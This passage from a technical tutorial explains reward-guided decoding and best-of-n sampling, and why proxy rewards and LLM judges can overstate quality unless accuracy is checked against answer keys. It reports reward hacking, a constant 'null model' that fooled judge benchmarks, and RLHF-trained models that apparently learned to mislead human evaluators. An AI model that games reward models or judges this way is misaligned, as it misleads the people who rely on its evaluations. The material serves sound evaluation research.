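# Checking reward-guided decoding and best-of-n sampling with verifiable task accuracy

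## What is reward-guided alignment at decoding time, and what does an accuracy check add?

A large language model generates text by drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) after another from a probability distribution. Two responses to the same question will therefore usually differ, and one is often better than the other. Alignment means making the better responses more likely. Most developers do this by further training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Reward-guided alignment at decoding time leaves the weights unchanged. A second model, the reward model, scores the first model's output, and a simple rule uses those scores to pick among finished responses or to steer a response as it is generated.

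Reward-guided alignment at decoding time is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that retraining takes a lot of resources while extra computation at serving time takes few, and the simplest of these methods needs no training. But the methods depend on the reward model's scores, so if it scores bad answers highly, they will select bad answers. One way to detect this is an accuracy check, which runs the method on questions with known answers and counts how many it gets right.

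### The base model and the reward model

The base model, which many papers call the reference policy, is the model whose outputs the method selects or steers. It may already have had a good deal of training for conversation, because "base" means only that the decoding method uses the model as it is.

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator, either a person or another AI model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect many such pairs and train on them a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, gives the Bradley–Terry loss as the usual training objective. Behind it stands a formula for the probability that an annotator picks response A over response B, where r is the score of each:

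P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the reward model until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as it can. Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of being chosen, while a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, a score of 2 may not mean the same thing on different questions.

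Some reward models are trained to predict correctness instead of preference. Wu describes early work on mathematics in which researchers trained a model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then used its scores to rank new solutions. Even these scores are predictions and can be wrong.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, the computable score the method maximises, from the true reward, the quality people want. The true reward is hard to observe for open-ended requests but easy to observe for some other tasks. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives passing a proof checker and passing a suite of unit tests as examples of what it can represent.

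### Choosing among finished responses, and steering unfinished ones

Best-of-n is the simplest method and the most common. For a given prompt:

1. Draw n responses from the base model, independently of one another.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each.
3. Return the response with the highest proxy reward.

With n = 1, best-of-n sampling is the same as sampling from the base model. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that a larger n raises the expected proxy reward, with diminishing returns, and takes more compute for generation. If we rank all the base model's possible responses to a prompt by score, the best of 4 samples is on average at the 80th percentile and the best of 64 is at about the 98th, which leaves little room for a larger n to improve the ranking.

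Soft best-of-n, which Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), replaces the hard choice with a weighted lottery:

1. Draw n responses from the base model, independently.
2. Compute the proxy reward r of each.
3. Give each response the weight e^(λr), and divide by the sum of the weights to get its probability.
4. Return one response, drawn at random with those probabilities.

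The number λ sets how strongly the scores affect which response is chosen. At λ = 0, every response has the same chance and the method matches the base model. As λ grows without limit, the method becomes best-of-n. Papers differ in how they use λ. Khalaf and colleagues multiply the reward by λ, as we do here, whereas the original paper divides by it, so a large λ means strong selection in the first paper and weak selection in the second.

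Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect which response it picks. Soft best-of-n depends on the gaps between scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. A value of λ that suits one reward model may therefore be far too high for another.

Reward-guided decoding uses the reward earlier, while the response is still incomplete. Token-level guidance chooses each next token by combining the base model's probability for each candidate with a reward signal. Segment-level guidance samples several candidate segments, scores the response so far with each one attached, and continues from one that scores well. Wu cites ARGS as an example of a token-level method and CARDS as a segment-level one.

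### One objective, and what KL divergence measures

These methods look different, but the literature treats them as approximate answers to one problem. Find the distribution π over responses that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

(expected proxy reward under π) − (1/λ) × (KL divergence of π from the base model)

The first term favors high scores. The second penalizes moving away from the base model, and λ sets their relative weight.

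KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each response, we divide its probability under the new distribution by its probability under the base model and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this value over responses sampled from the new distribution. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

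The exact solution multiplies the base model's probability of each response by e^(λr) and rescales the results to sum to one. Nobody can sample from it directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response. Soft best-of-n approximates it with n draws, and Verdun and colleagues prove that the divergence from the exact solution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Best-of-n also re-weights the base model's responses, but with a different weighting function. Lin Gui, Cristina Garbacea and Victor Veitch make this comparison in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024). They place best-of-n in the same family as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, which pursues the same objective by changing the model's weights.

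For best-of-n the divergence has a well-known formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from a response's score quantile u, the share of the base model's responses to that prompt that score below it. Under the base model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so a response at quantile u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under best-of-n as under the base model. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives the formula, which equals 0 for n = 1, about 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 3.17 for n = 64. A value of 3.17 nats means that a typical winner of 64 draws is about 24 times as likely under best-of-64 as under the base model.

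Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although papers had for years quoted it as an exact value. In their counterexample, the base model has only two possible responses, equally likely, and the reward model scores one above the other. Best-of-n then returns the lower-scoring one with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact for moderate n when each individual response is very improbable, as with long written solutions, but it can greatly overestimate the divergence when the whole response is a single option letter.

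The usual reason for penalising divergence, given by Beirami and colleagues, is that a small divergence implies that the base model's capabilities largely survive. This is fair for small values, but it gives very little assurance at the values people use in practice, because the formula depends on n but not on the reward model. For a question that the base model answers correctly nine times in ten, best-of-64 is almost certain to be correct if the reward model ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With the opposite ranking, best-of-64 is correct only when all 64 draws are correct, about one time in 850. The formula gives 3.17 nats in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the answers.

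### Why a loss must come from the selection

When further training makes a model worse at mathematics, the decline can have many causes, since the training has changed the model itself. At decoding time there are fewer possible causes. Gui and colleagues describe a fall in correctness under best-of-n as a regression that the selection budget alone causes, with "not a single weight updated"; using less computation reverses it. The base model remains available at n = 1 or with the guidance turned off. The natural baseline for an accuracy check is therefore the same model on the same prompts without the reward, and any real difference between the two comes from selection or steering.

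*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) divides best-of-n into a generation phase followed by a selection phase. If the base model answers correctly with probability p, at least one of n draws is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and no reward model can raise accuracy above that limit. The gap between the limit and the measured accuracy is the accuracy lost in selection. Steered decoding can't be divided this cleanly, because the reward shapes the text as it is generated and may produce a response that the base model would almost never have written.

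### Tasks with an answer key

Yano and colleagues define a verifiable problem as one with a set of correct answers, where a response is correct if and only if it belongs to that set. In practice, a fixed rule can mark responses to such a problem without any judgement of quality. The true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so its average over prompts is accuracy.

For a math word problem whose answer is 25, the marking rule extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 25. For a multiple-choice chemistry question, the answer key holds one letter, such as C. For a coding prompt that asks for a function to remove duplicates from a list, the rule runs the function on a set of test inputs and requires the right output on each.

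Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, released Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines a large set of human preferences with a set of responses marked for correctness. The marked responses come from five existing benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), MBPP+ (short programming problems) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). Gui and colleagues reuse these pools, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four base models. Researchers can then use a new reward model to score the marked responses without generating any of their own.

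A rule that marks answers against a key can't be used to choose answers to users' questions, because those questions come without a key. Code is a partial exception. Wu mentions PG-TD, a method that steers generation by the share of test cases a program passes. The tests then serve as the proxy reward, so a fair accuracy check needs other tests that the method has not used.

### Four answers to one question

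Suppose the prompt is: "A teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59. How many are left?" The correct answer is 84 − 59 = 25. The base model produces four responses, and a reward model scores them. (The numbers are invented.)

| Response | Final answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps and a friendly closing line, with a slip in the subtraction | 35 | 2.6 | 0 |
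| One line of working | 25 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Adds 59 instead of subtracting it | 143 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Takes 7 × 12 to be 74 | 15 | 0.3 | 0 |

Best-of-4 returns 35, which is wrong, so its true reward is 0. Its proxy reward is 2.6, well above the average of 1.5 for the four responses, so anyone who looked only at the proxy reward would report an improvement. The pool did contain a correct response, but best-of-n succeeds only when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one (Yano and colleagues), and the highest-scoring correct response here got 2.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that half-point gap predicts that annotators would pick the wrong answer 62% of the time. A working reward model can make this error if it moderately favors tidy presentation.

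The same four responses also show what happens on the way to n = 4. Take every possible subset of a given size, pick the top scorer in each, and average:

| n | Average proxy reward of the chosen response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 2.17 | 33% |
| 3 | 2.48 | 25% |
| 4 | 2.60 | 0% |

The proxy reward rises at every step, while accuracy rises a little and then collapses. Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern inference-time reward hacking. Their term for the strength beyond which the true reward falls is the hacking threshold, which is n = 2 here. Soft best-of-n over all four responses with λ = 1 would return the correct one 32% of the time, because it selects at random and can still pick the response ranked second.

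This example uses one question with made-up scores and is designed to fail, so it can't show how often such failures happen. Gui and colleagues found that they were rare on the PPE pools and that all of them were in code generation. But the table does show that, in this example, the failure can't be detected from the proxy rewards alone.

### On-task checks and side-effect checks

Researchers use accuracy in two designs that answer different questions, and results from the two are easy to confuse.

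An on-task check tests whether selecting by reward picks more correct answers. The reward is supposed to help on the same prompts where accuracy is measured, so accuracy should rise above the base model's, and even no change is disappointing. Huang and colleagues ran this check on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the OASST reward model. The accuracy of best-of-n first rose above the base model's and then declined as n grew. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) presents a faster relative of soft best-of-n that takes its draft text from a smaller model. It also evaluates the method by accuracy, on GSM8K, MATH500 and three other reasoning benchmarks.

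A side-effect check tests whether a decoder designed for some other purpose reduces task accuracy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a typical candidate. Its method steers a frozen model with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and sets the balance between the two on a small calibration set. Such a decoder isn't expected to improve arithmetic, but it might make it worse, perhaps by favouring cautious or chatty continuations where the problem needs a line of algebra. Evaluators therefore give the steered model mathematics or coding problems and hope to see no change in accuracy.

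Whether an accuracy check is on-task depends on what the reward was meant to do, not on the benchmark, so GSM8K can serve for either kind of check. A general-purpose preference model is a borderline case, but its developers presumably want it to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, so it seems reasonable to hold it to the on-task standard whenever it selects answers to math questions.

The two kinds of check also help diagnose different problems. A drop in on-task accuracy suggests that the reward model ranks right and wrong answers poorly, or that the method follows that ranking too strongly. A drop in a side-effect check may occur even when the reward model does its own job well, since a model that judges harm accurately may still be unsuited to guiding a proof. The remedy might then be to switch the guidance off for certain prompts. A side-effect check has to run with the guidance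 on, because switching it off leaves only the unchanged base model, which cannot show side effects of the guidance.

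## Why are reward scores and preference judgements not enough?

Best-of-n almost automatically raises the average proxy reward of the chosen responses, which is the easiest result to report. The average would rise with n even if the reward model produced random numbers, so a rise confirms only that the selection ran.

### The winner's curse

We can treat each proxy reward as the response's true quality plus an error. Picking the highest score favours good responses, but also responses whose error happens to be positive. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the reward model does not generally score too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, gives one common measure of it, the gap between the selected option's estimate and its true mean.

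Suppose all the responses to a prompt have a true quality of 5, and the reward model adds or subtracts one point at random. A single response scores 5 on average. The higher-scoring of two averages 5.5, and the highest-scoring of four averages 5.875, because at least one of the four gets the extra point 15 times in 16. Choosing from more responses therefore raises the average score without changing the true quality.

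Responses usually differ in quality, so selection brings a real gain and a false one together. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the false part, which it identifies with what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and κ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, then h² is one half and σ is 1.41. The best of 4 has an average score of 1.46 and an average true quality of 0.73, and the best of 64 has 3.31 and 1.66. Half of the reported gain is error at every n, but true quality still rises with n. The winner's curse alone makes the reward a poor measure of how much a method helps. For accuracy to fall, the errors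 must also concentrate wrong answers in the highest score quantiles, as the next section discusses.

A developer who tries several decoding settings and keeps the best-scoring one adds another round of selection. The same paper gives an example that applies here, in which a change lowers true quality by one point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The measurement shows an improvement about one time in six. In those cases the error averages 1.53 points, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a point.

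Measuring the winner again on fresh data, the usual remedy, doesn't work with a fixed reward model, because the model gives the same response the same score every time. Good average accuracy isn't much protection either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model whose error on past data can be made arbitrarily small. The option this model rates highest still has a real value of zero, because choosing by the model's ratings leads to a region where it predicts badly. Similarly, a reward model could rank ordinary pairs of responses well and still be wrong about the response it scores highest out of 64.

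### Reward models that favour a style

The errors in the examples above were random, but real reward models often favour the same surface features across prompts. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RM-Bench* with pairs of correct and incorrect responses. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly, checked the responses against answer keys or unit tests, and kept one correct and one incorrect response per prompt. They then produced each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the correct response higher.

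The top-ranked of nearly 40 reward models scored the correct response higher in 74.7% of comparisons when both responses had the same style. This rose to 89.0% when the correct response was more elaborate (longer or better formatted), but fell to 46.6%, worse than guessing, when the wrong response was more elaborate. When the wrong response was more elaborate, the figure was only 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code.

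One of their examples shows how little a factual error can change a reward score. Another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a decorative clause to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

The test used reward models from 2024, and its responses probably differ more in style than n responses from one base model would. The same-style figure is perhaps the better guide to an average best-of-n comparison. The bias also doesn't run in the same direction for every model, since one of the twenty best did better when the wrong response was the elaborate one. But a single wrong response with an attractive style can be enough to make best-of-n choose wrongly, and a larger n makes such a response more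 likely.

### The LLM judge as a second opinion

Researchers therefore usually report a preference score as well. An LLM judge compares two responses to the same prompt, one from the method and one from a baseline, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the method wins. Because the judge took no part in the selection, its random errors are unrelated to the reward model's, but the two may share systematic errors. If both favor long, confident, well-formatted answers, best-of-n will select such answers and the judge will prefer them, so the reward score and the win rate will rise even if no more answers are correct.

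In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined which qualities of a response influence a judge's verdict. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline, and asked the judge to rate five qualities as well as give an overall preference. Across four judges, the style rating had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, against 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Part of the correlation may be a halo effect, since the same judge rated each quality and gave the overall preference.

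Their second experiment avoids that problem. They altered one model's responses and had a judge score them again. Changing one important fact in each response, for instance from "always" to "never", lowered the score by 13%. Rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged, lowered it by 96%. They also compared models before and after a round of preference training. In one case, the Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 while accuracy on world-knowledge questions fell from 23.6% to 21.8%. A judge's score can therefore more than double while accuracy drops, although this result comes from training rather than decoding.

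*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) went further by testing a "null model" that returns the same text, unrelated to the question, for every prompt. This text achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, another judge-based benchmark, and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto. On a set of maths problems it would score close to zero. The result shows that a win rate can be very misleading, but it doesn't measure how misleading win rates usually are, because the text was a deliberate attack and ordinary sampling is unlikely to produce anything like it.

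### Judges in 2026

Newer judges are better, though unevenly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. MT-Bench measures how often a judge agrees with human preferences, leaving out ties. JudgeBench measures how often it picks the objectively correct response. A selection of their results:

| Judge | Agreement with human preferences | Picks the correct response |
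|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% |

The judges hardly differ in how often they agree with people (first column), but their accuracy at identifying the correct answer varies by 32 points (second column). Llama 3.3 70B agrees with people about as often as the best judges do, yet its accuracy is not much better than chance. Papers that justify a judge by its agreement with people therefore give little evidence of whether it detects mistakes. The researchers switched off the reasoning that some of these models write before answering, so those models may usually perform better.

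Whether judges still favour longer responses depends on the test. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions and found almost no correlation between response length and verdict for any of the 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded responses with filler and found clear differences between model families. Three judges preferred the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude preferred the shorter one. All of them preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

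Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated a set of bias tests on five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They changed one irrelevant feature of a comparison at a time and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the judge was rerun on the same prompt. Swapping the order of the two responses changed at most 6 verdicts in 100, compared with 21 and 37 for two judges from 2024. All five judges now penalised padding, but an emotional tone or an invented citation still swayed them about as much as it had swayed the older judges.

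A judge that penalizes padding is also biased. If a test pads only the worse response, this bias makes the judge look unusually accurate, so Lukassen and colleagues padded the better response too. A similar bias can distort comparisons of decoding methods. If best-of-n picks longer responses, a judge that penalizes length will understate its benefit.

Adding a second judge may not help much, because the study suggests that different kinds of automatic scorer can fail on the same prompts. It also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These were more biased overall than the LLM judges, but they tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the prompt effects. The study didn't test reward models, so it doesn't show how far they share these weaknesses.

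### Human approval

Replacing the judge model with human evaluators doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning on two verifiable tasks, answering questions about a long story and solving programming problems. Evaluators then had three minutes per question, or ten minutes per program, to decide whether an output was correct. Training raised approval by 6.0 and 9.4 points in two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also approved a larger share of the wrong outputs. In programming, that share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

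In the programming experiment, the proxy reward was whether a program passed the two easiest unit tests. Evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this proxy (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). Under time pressure, the evaluators were checking roughly what the proxy checked, so their approval couldn't serve as an independent test of the proxy.

But the story experiments have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw only a short extract, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When they supplied the full story and used a newer base model, accuracy rose from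 49% to 72% as reward increased. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

The original numbers are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. The mechanism is still plausible when a scorer can't check the content, which can happen even when no text is missing. A reward model given a full proof but unable to assess its reasoning seems to have much the same limitation.

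### What a preference score adds

The judge is still useful because it can assess clarity, which accuracy can't measure. A marking rule gives the same mark to two responses that both end in 25, even if one explains the working and the other is a muddle. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which both responses reach the right answer but one is clearer. Without added cues, the 2026 judges picked the clearer one 94–98% of the time. With the cues, this fell to 77–84%, which is still well above chance.

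A length-controlled win rate, introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), removes part of the bias. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. It then estimates what the preference would be if the lengths were equal. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98, though users' votes don't measure correctness either. Even with this correction, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths, and the null model's 86.5% was also length-controlled.

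An answer key is still useful even if a judge finds the correct response in 96% of benchmark pairs, because best-of-n doesn't return typical responses. When it returns a wrong one, the reward model has scored that response above every correct response in the pool, so it is likely to be among the more convincing mistakes. The judge's error rate on such responses could be much higher than on the benchmark. Verifiable tasks already have an answer key, and a response's style doesn't affect whether its answer matches the key.

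### Reading the three measures together

Results are hardest to interpret when reward and preference rise but accuracy falls. The judge may have overlooked the new mistakes, or the method may have improved the tone of the responses while making more of them wrong. Unlike the overall win rate, a win rate split by correctness can distinguish these cases.

Suppose a guided method answers 200 questions and its accuracy is 64%, against 70% for the base model. Its win rate is 61.5%. The last two columns show two ways in which the same win rate could arise (all the numbers are invented):

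| Which responses are correct | Questions | Guided wins, judge notices mistakes | Guided wins, judge overlooks mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 78 | 75 |
| Base model only | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Guided only | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Neither | 52 | 32 | 30 |

A judge that notices mistakes usually rejects the guided response when only the base model is right, but prefers it in 65% of the pairs where both are right. This pattern would be expected if guidance improved tone but reduced correctness. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use, and for an arithmetic tutor it probably isn't. A judge that overlooks mistakes prefers the guided response about equally often whether it is right or wrong, so its win rate can't show whether the lost accuracy matters. In both cases, human readers should compare the pairs with two correct responses, or the judge should compare them again with length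 and formatting made equal, to check that the gain in tone is more than a shared bias. The decisive row has only 20 questions, so a real study would need more data.

The table below covers the other combinations too. "Flat" means no change beyond what chance would produce.

| Proxy reward | Preference | Accuracy | Most likely readings | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | A general improvement, or one limited to this task | Repeat the check on a different verifiable task |
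| Up | Up | Flat | Clearer answers that are no more correct, or a bias that judge and reward model share | Make length and formatting equal, then compare pairs in which both answers are correct |
| Up | Up | Down | Better tone at the cost of correctness, mistakes that the judge overlooks, or correct answers in a form that the marking rule can't read | Read a sample of the failures, then split the win rate by correctness |
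| Up | Down | Up | Correct answers in a style that the judge dislikes, or a judge that can't follow them | Show the judge the answer key and compare again |
| Up | Down | Flat | A quirk of this reward model, or a judge that penalises length | Compute a length-controlled win rate, and score the responses with another reward model |
| Up | Down | Down | Reward hacking, or a fault such as cut-off responses | Read the failures, then reduce n or λ; under reward hacking, accuracy should recover |
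| Flat | Up or down | Flat | Selection too weak to matter, with an unstable or order-sensitive judge | Draw new samples and judge each pair in both orders |
| Flat | Up or down | Up or down | Unequal settings for the two methods, or a side effect of the steering procedure | Run the same code with the reward's weight at zero |

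## How can a higher reward lead to fewer correct answers?

Random scoring errors inflate the winner's score, but they don't necessarily lower accuracy. For accuracy to fall as n grows, responses at the top of the reward model's ranking must be wrong more often than those slightly further down. Best-of-n picks from closer to the top as n grows, so it eventually picks wrong answers more often. A short formula makes this precise, and much of the theory consists of deriving its consequences.

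### From scores to accuracy

Take one prompt, and suppose that no two responses to it get exactly the same score. As in the derivation of the KL formula, the winner's score quantile u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the derivative of the probability uⁿ that all n draws fall below u. Let Q(u), the calibration curve, be the average accuracy of responses at quantile u. A winner at quantile u is correct with probability Q(u), the same as any other response there, because the losing draws are independent of it and carry no further information about whether it is right. Weighting Q(u) by the density and adding up over all quantiles gives the expected accuracy of best-of-n, V(n):

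V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Gui and colleagues call this the quantile identity and treat it as a standard result. The identity also holds for a whole benchmark if Q is the average of the individual prompts' curves.

Best-of-n accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses to each prompt, so two reward models with the same rankings give the same accuracy at every n. The selected response's score has a mean quantile of n/(n+1), regardless of the reward model's quality.

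As n grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. The top 1% of responses supplies 1% of the winners at n = 1, 15% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64. Accuracy at large n therefore depends almost entirely on a small part of Q near u = 1, and that part barely affects the averages in most reward-model benchmarks.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model recognises careful work fairly well but gives its very highest scores to long, confident answers that are mostly wrong. Let Q be 0.5 below the median score, 0.8 from there to the 95th percentile and 0.3 above it. (These numbers are invented.) The formula then gives:

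| n | Winner's mean score quantile | Winners from the bottom half | Winners from the 50th–95th percentile | Winners from the top 5% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 12.5% | 73.2% | 14.3% | 0.691 |
| 16 | 0.941 | under 0.1% | 44.0% | 56.0% | 0.520 |
| 64 | 0.985 | under 0.1% | 3.8% | 96.2% | 0.319 |

Each accuracy is a weighted average of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. Accuracy peaks at n = 3, where most selected answers come from the accurate middle group rather than the weak bottom half. By n = 9 it has dropped below the base model's 0.625, and it approaches 0.3 as n grows further, even though the selected answer's mean reward quantile keeps rising.

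A benchmark of pairwise comparisons would barely detect this fault. With this Q, the reward model prefers a correct response to a wrong one for the same prompt 61% of the time. If accuracy in the top 5% were 0.8 instead of 0.3, that figure would rise only to 66%, but accuracy at n = 64 would rise from 0.32 to 0.80.

Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built a proxy reward with this kind of fault. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and set the proxy reward equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. As n increased, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. When they reversed the relationship only in the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

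### What one more draw changes

Gui and colleagues also derive a formula for the effect of a single extra draw. The new response matters only if it outscores the current winner. When it does, accuracy changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. The old winner lies below a level u with probability uⁿ, and the new draw lies above it with probability 1 − u, so the selection jumps across u with probability uⁿ(1 − u). Adding up the rises and falls of Q, each weighted by that probability, gives:

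V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

In the worked example, Q changes at only two places, rising by 0.3 at the median and falling by 0.5 at the 95th percentile. Adding a fourth draw to the first three moves the selection across the median with probability 0.5³ × 0.5, or 6.3%, which adds 0.019 to accuracy. It moves the selection across the 95th percentile with probability 0.95³ × 0.05, or 4.3%, which subtracts 0.021. The fourth draw therefore slightly lowers accuracy.

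Once an extra draw fails to help, no later draw will, because each further draw halves the gain at the median but shrinks the loss at the 95th percentile by only 5%. The same reasoning applies to any calibration curve that rises to a single peak and then falls.

The crossing probability is highest at u = n/(n+1), so the effect of an extra draw depends mostly on Q near where the current winner tends to lie. A fault in Q higher up goes undetected until n is large enough for the winner to reach it. Gui and colleagues prove that if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ of responses, the resulting accuracies differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a fault in the top 0.1%, the limit is 3 percentage points at n = 32 but 63 points at n = 1,000. An accuracy curve that keeps rising up to n = 32 is therefore weak evidence about n = 1,000, and Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating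 beyond the number of responses in the pool.

### How often can accuracy turn?

In the worked example accuracy turns once, from rising to falling. Khalaf and colleagues have a theorem to the effect that one turn is the most that can happen. It covers selection methods with a single strength setting, such as n, that meet two conditions:

- Raising the strength must shift probability towards higher-scoring responses in a strictly ordered way, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with the score. For best-of-8 against best-of-4 the ratio is 2u⁴, which does increase with u.
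- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the strength must also increase with the score. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + ln u.

For any bounded true reward, they conclude, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four shapes, which they tell apart by the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the score range:

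| Shape, in their terms | Slope at the lowest scores | Slope at the highest scores | True reward as optimisation gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Up or level | Up or level | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Down or level | Down or level | Falls throughout |

The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result. Steady improvement is one of the four outcomes the theorem permits, and the theorem doesn't show that it is unlikely. The theorem does rule out a curve with several turns, so if hacking occurs, accuracy has a single peak that an evaluator can search for.

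Even this weaker claim needs a further condition. In another invented calibration curve, Q is 0.5 below the median, 0.8 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.2 from there to the 99th, and 1.0 above that. The true reward is bounded and best-of-n meets both conditions, but accuracy changes direction twice, rising from 0.598 at n = 1 to 0.627 at n = 2, falling to 0.430 at n = 16, and rising to 0.939 at n = 256. The gap in the proof seems to be in its last step, which applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

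Gui and colleagues prove a version that covers this case. The accuracy curve V(n) has no more turning points than the calibration curve Q, because best-of-n averages over Q, and this averaging can remove turning points but can't add them. If Q never falls, accuracy never falls either. If Q rises and then falls, accuracy also rises and then falls, or it falls from the first extra draw if Q peaks early enough. In the counterexample, Q has two turning points, so accuracy can also have two.

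Curves with more than one turn seem unusual for a single prompt, because the reward model would have to go wrong at high scores and recover at the highest. They could arise more easily for a benchmark. Gui and colleagues point out that averaging easy prompts, whose curves peak early, with hard prompts, whose curves peak late, can produce several turns even though each prompt's curve has only one. An evaluator who sees a benchmark average start to fall therefore can't be sure that it has passed its highest point.

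### Which scoring errors put wrong answers on top

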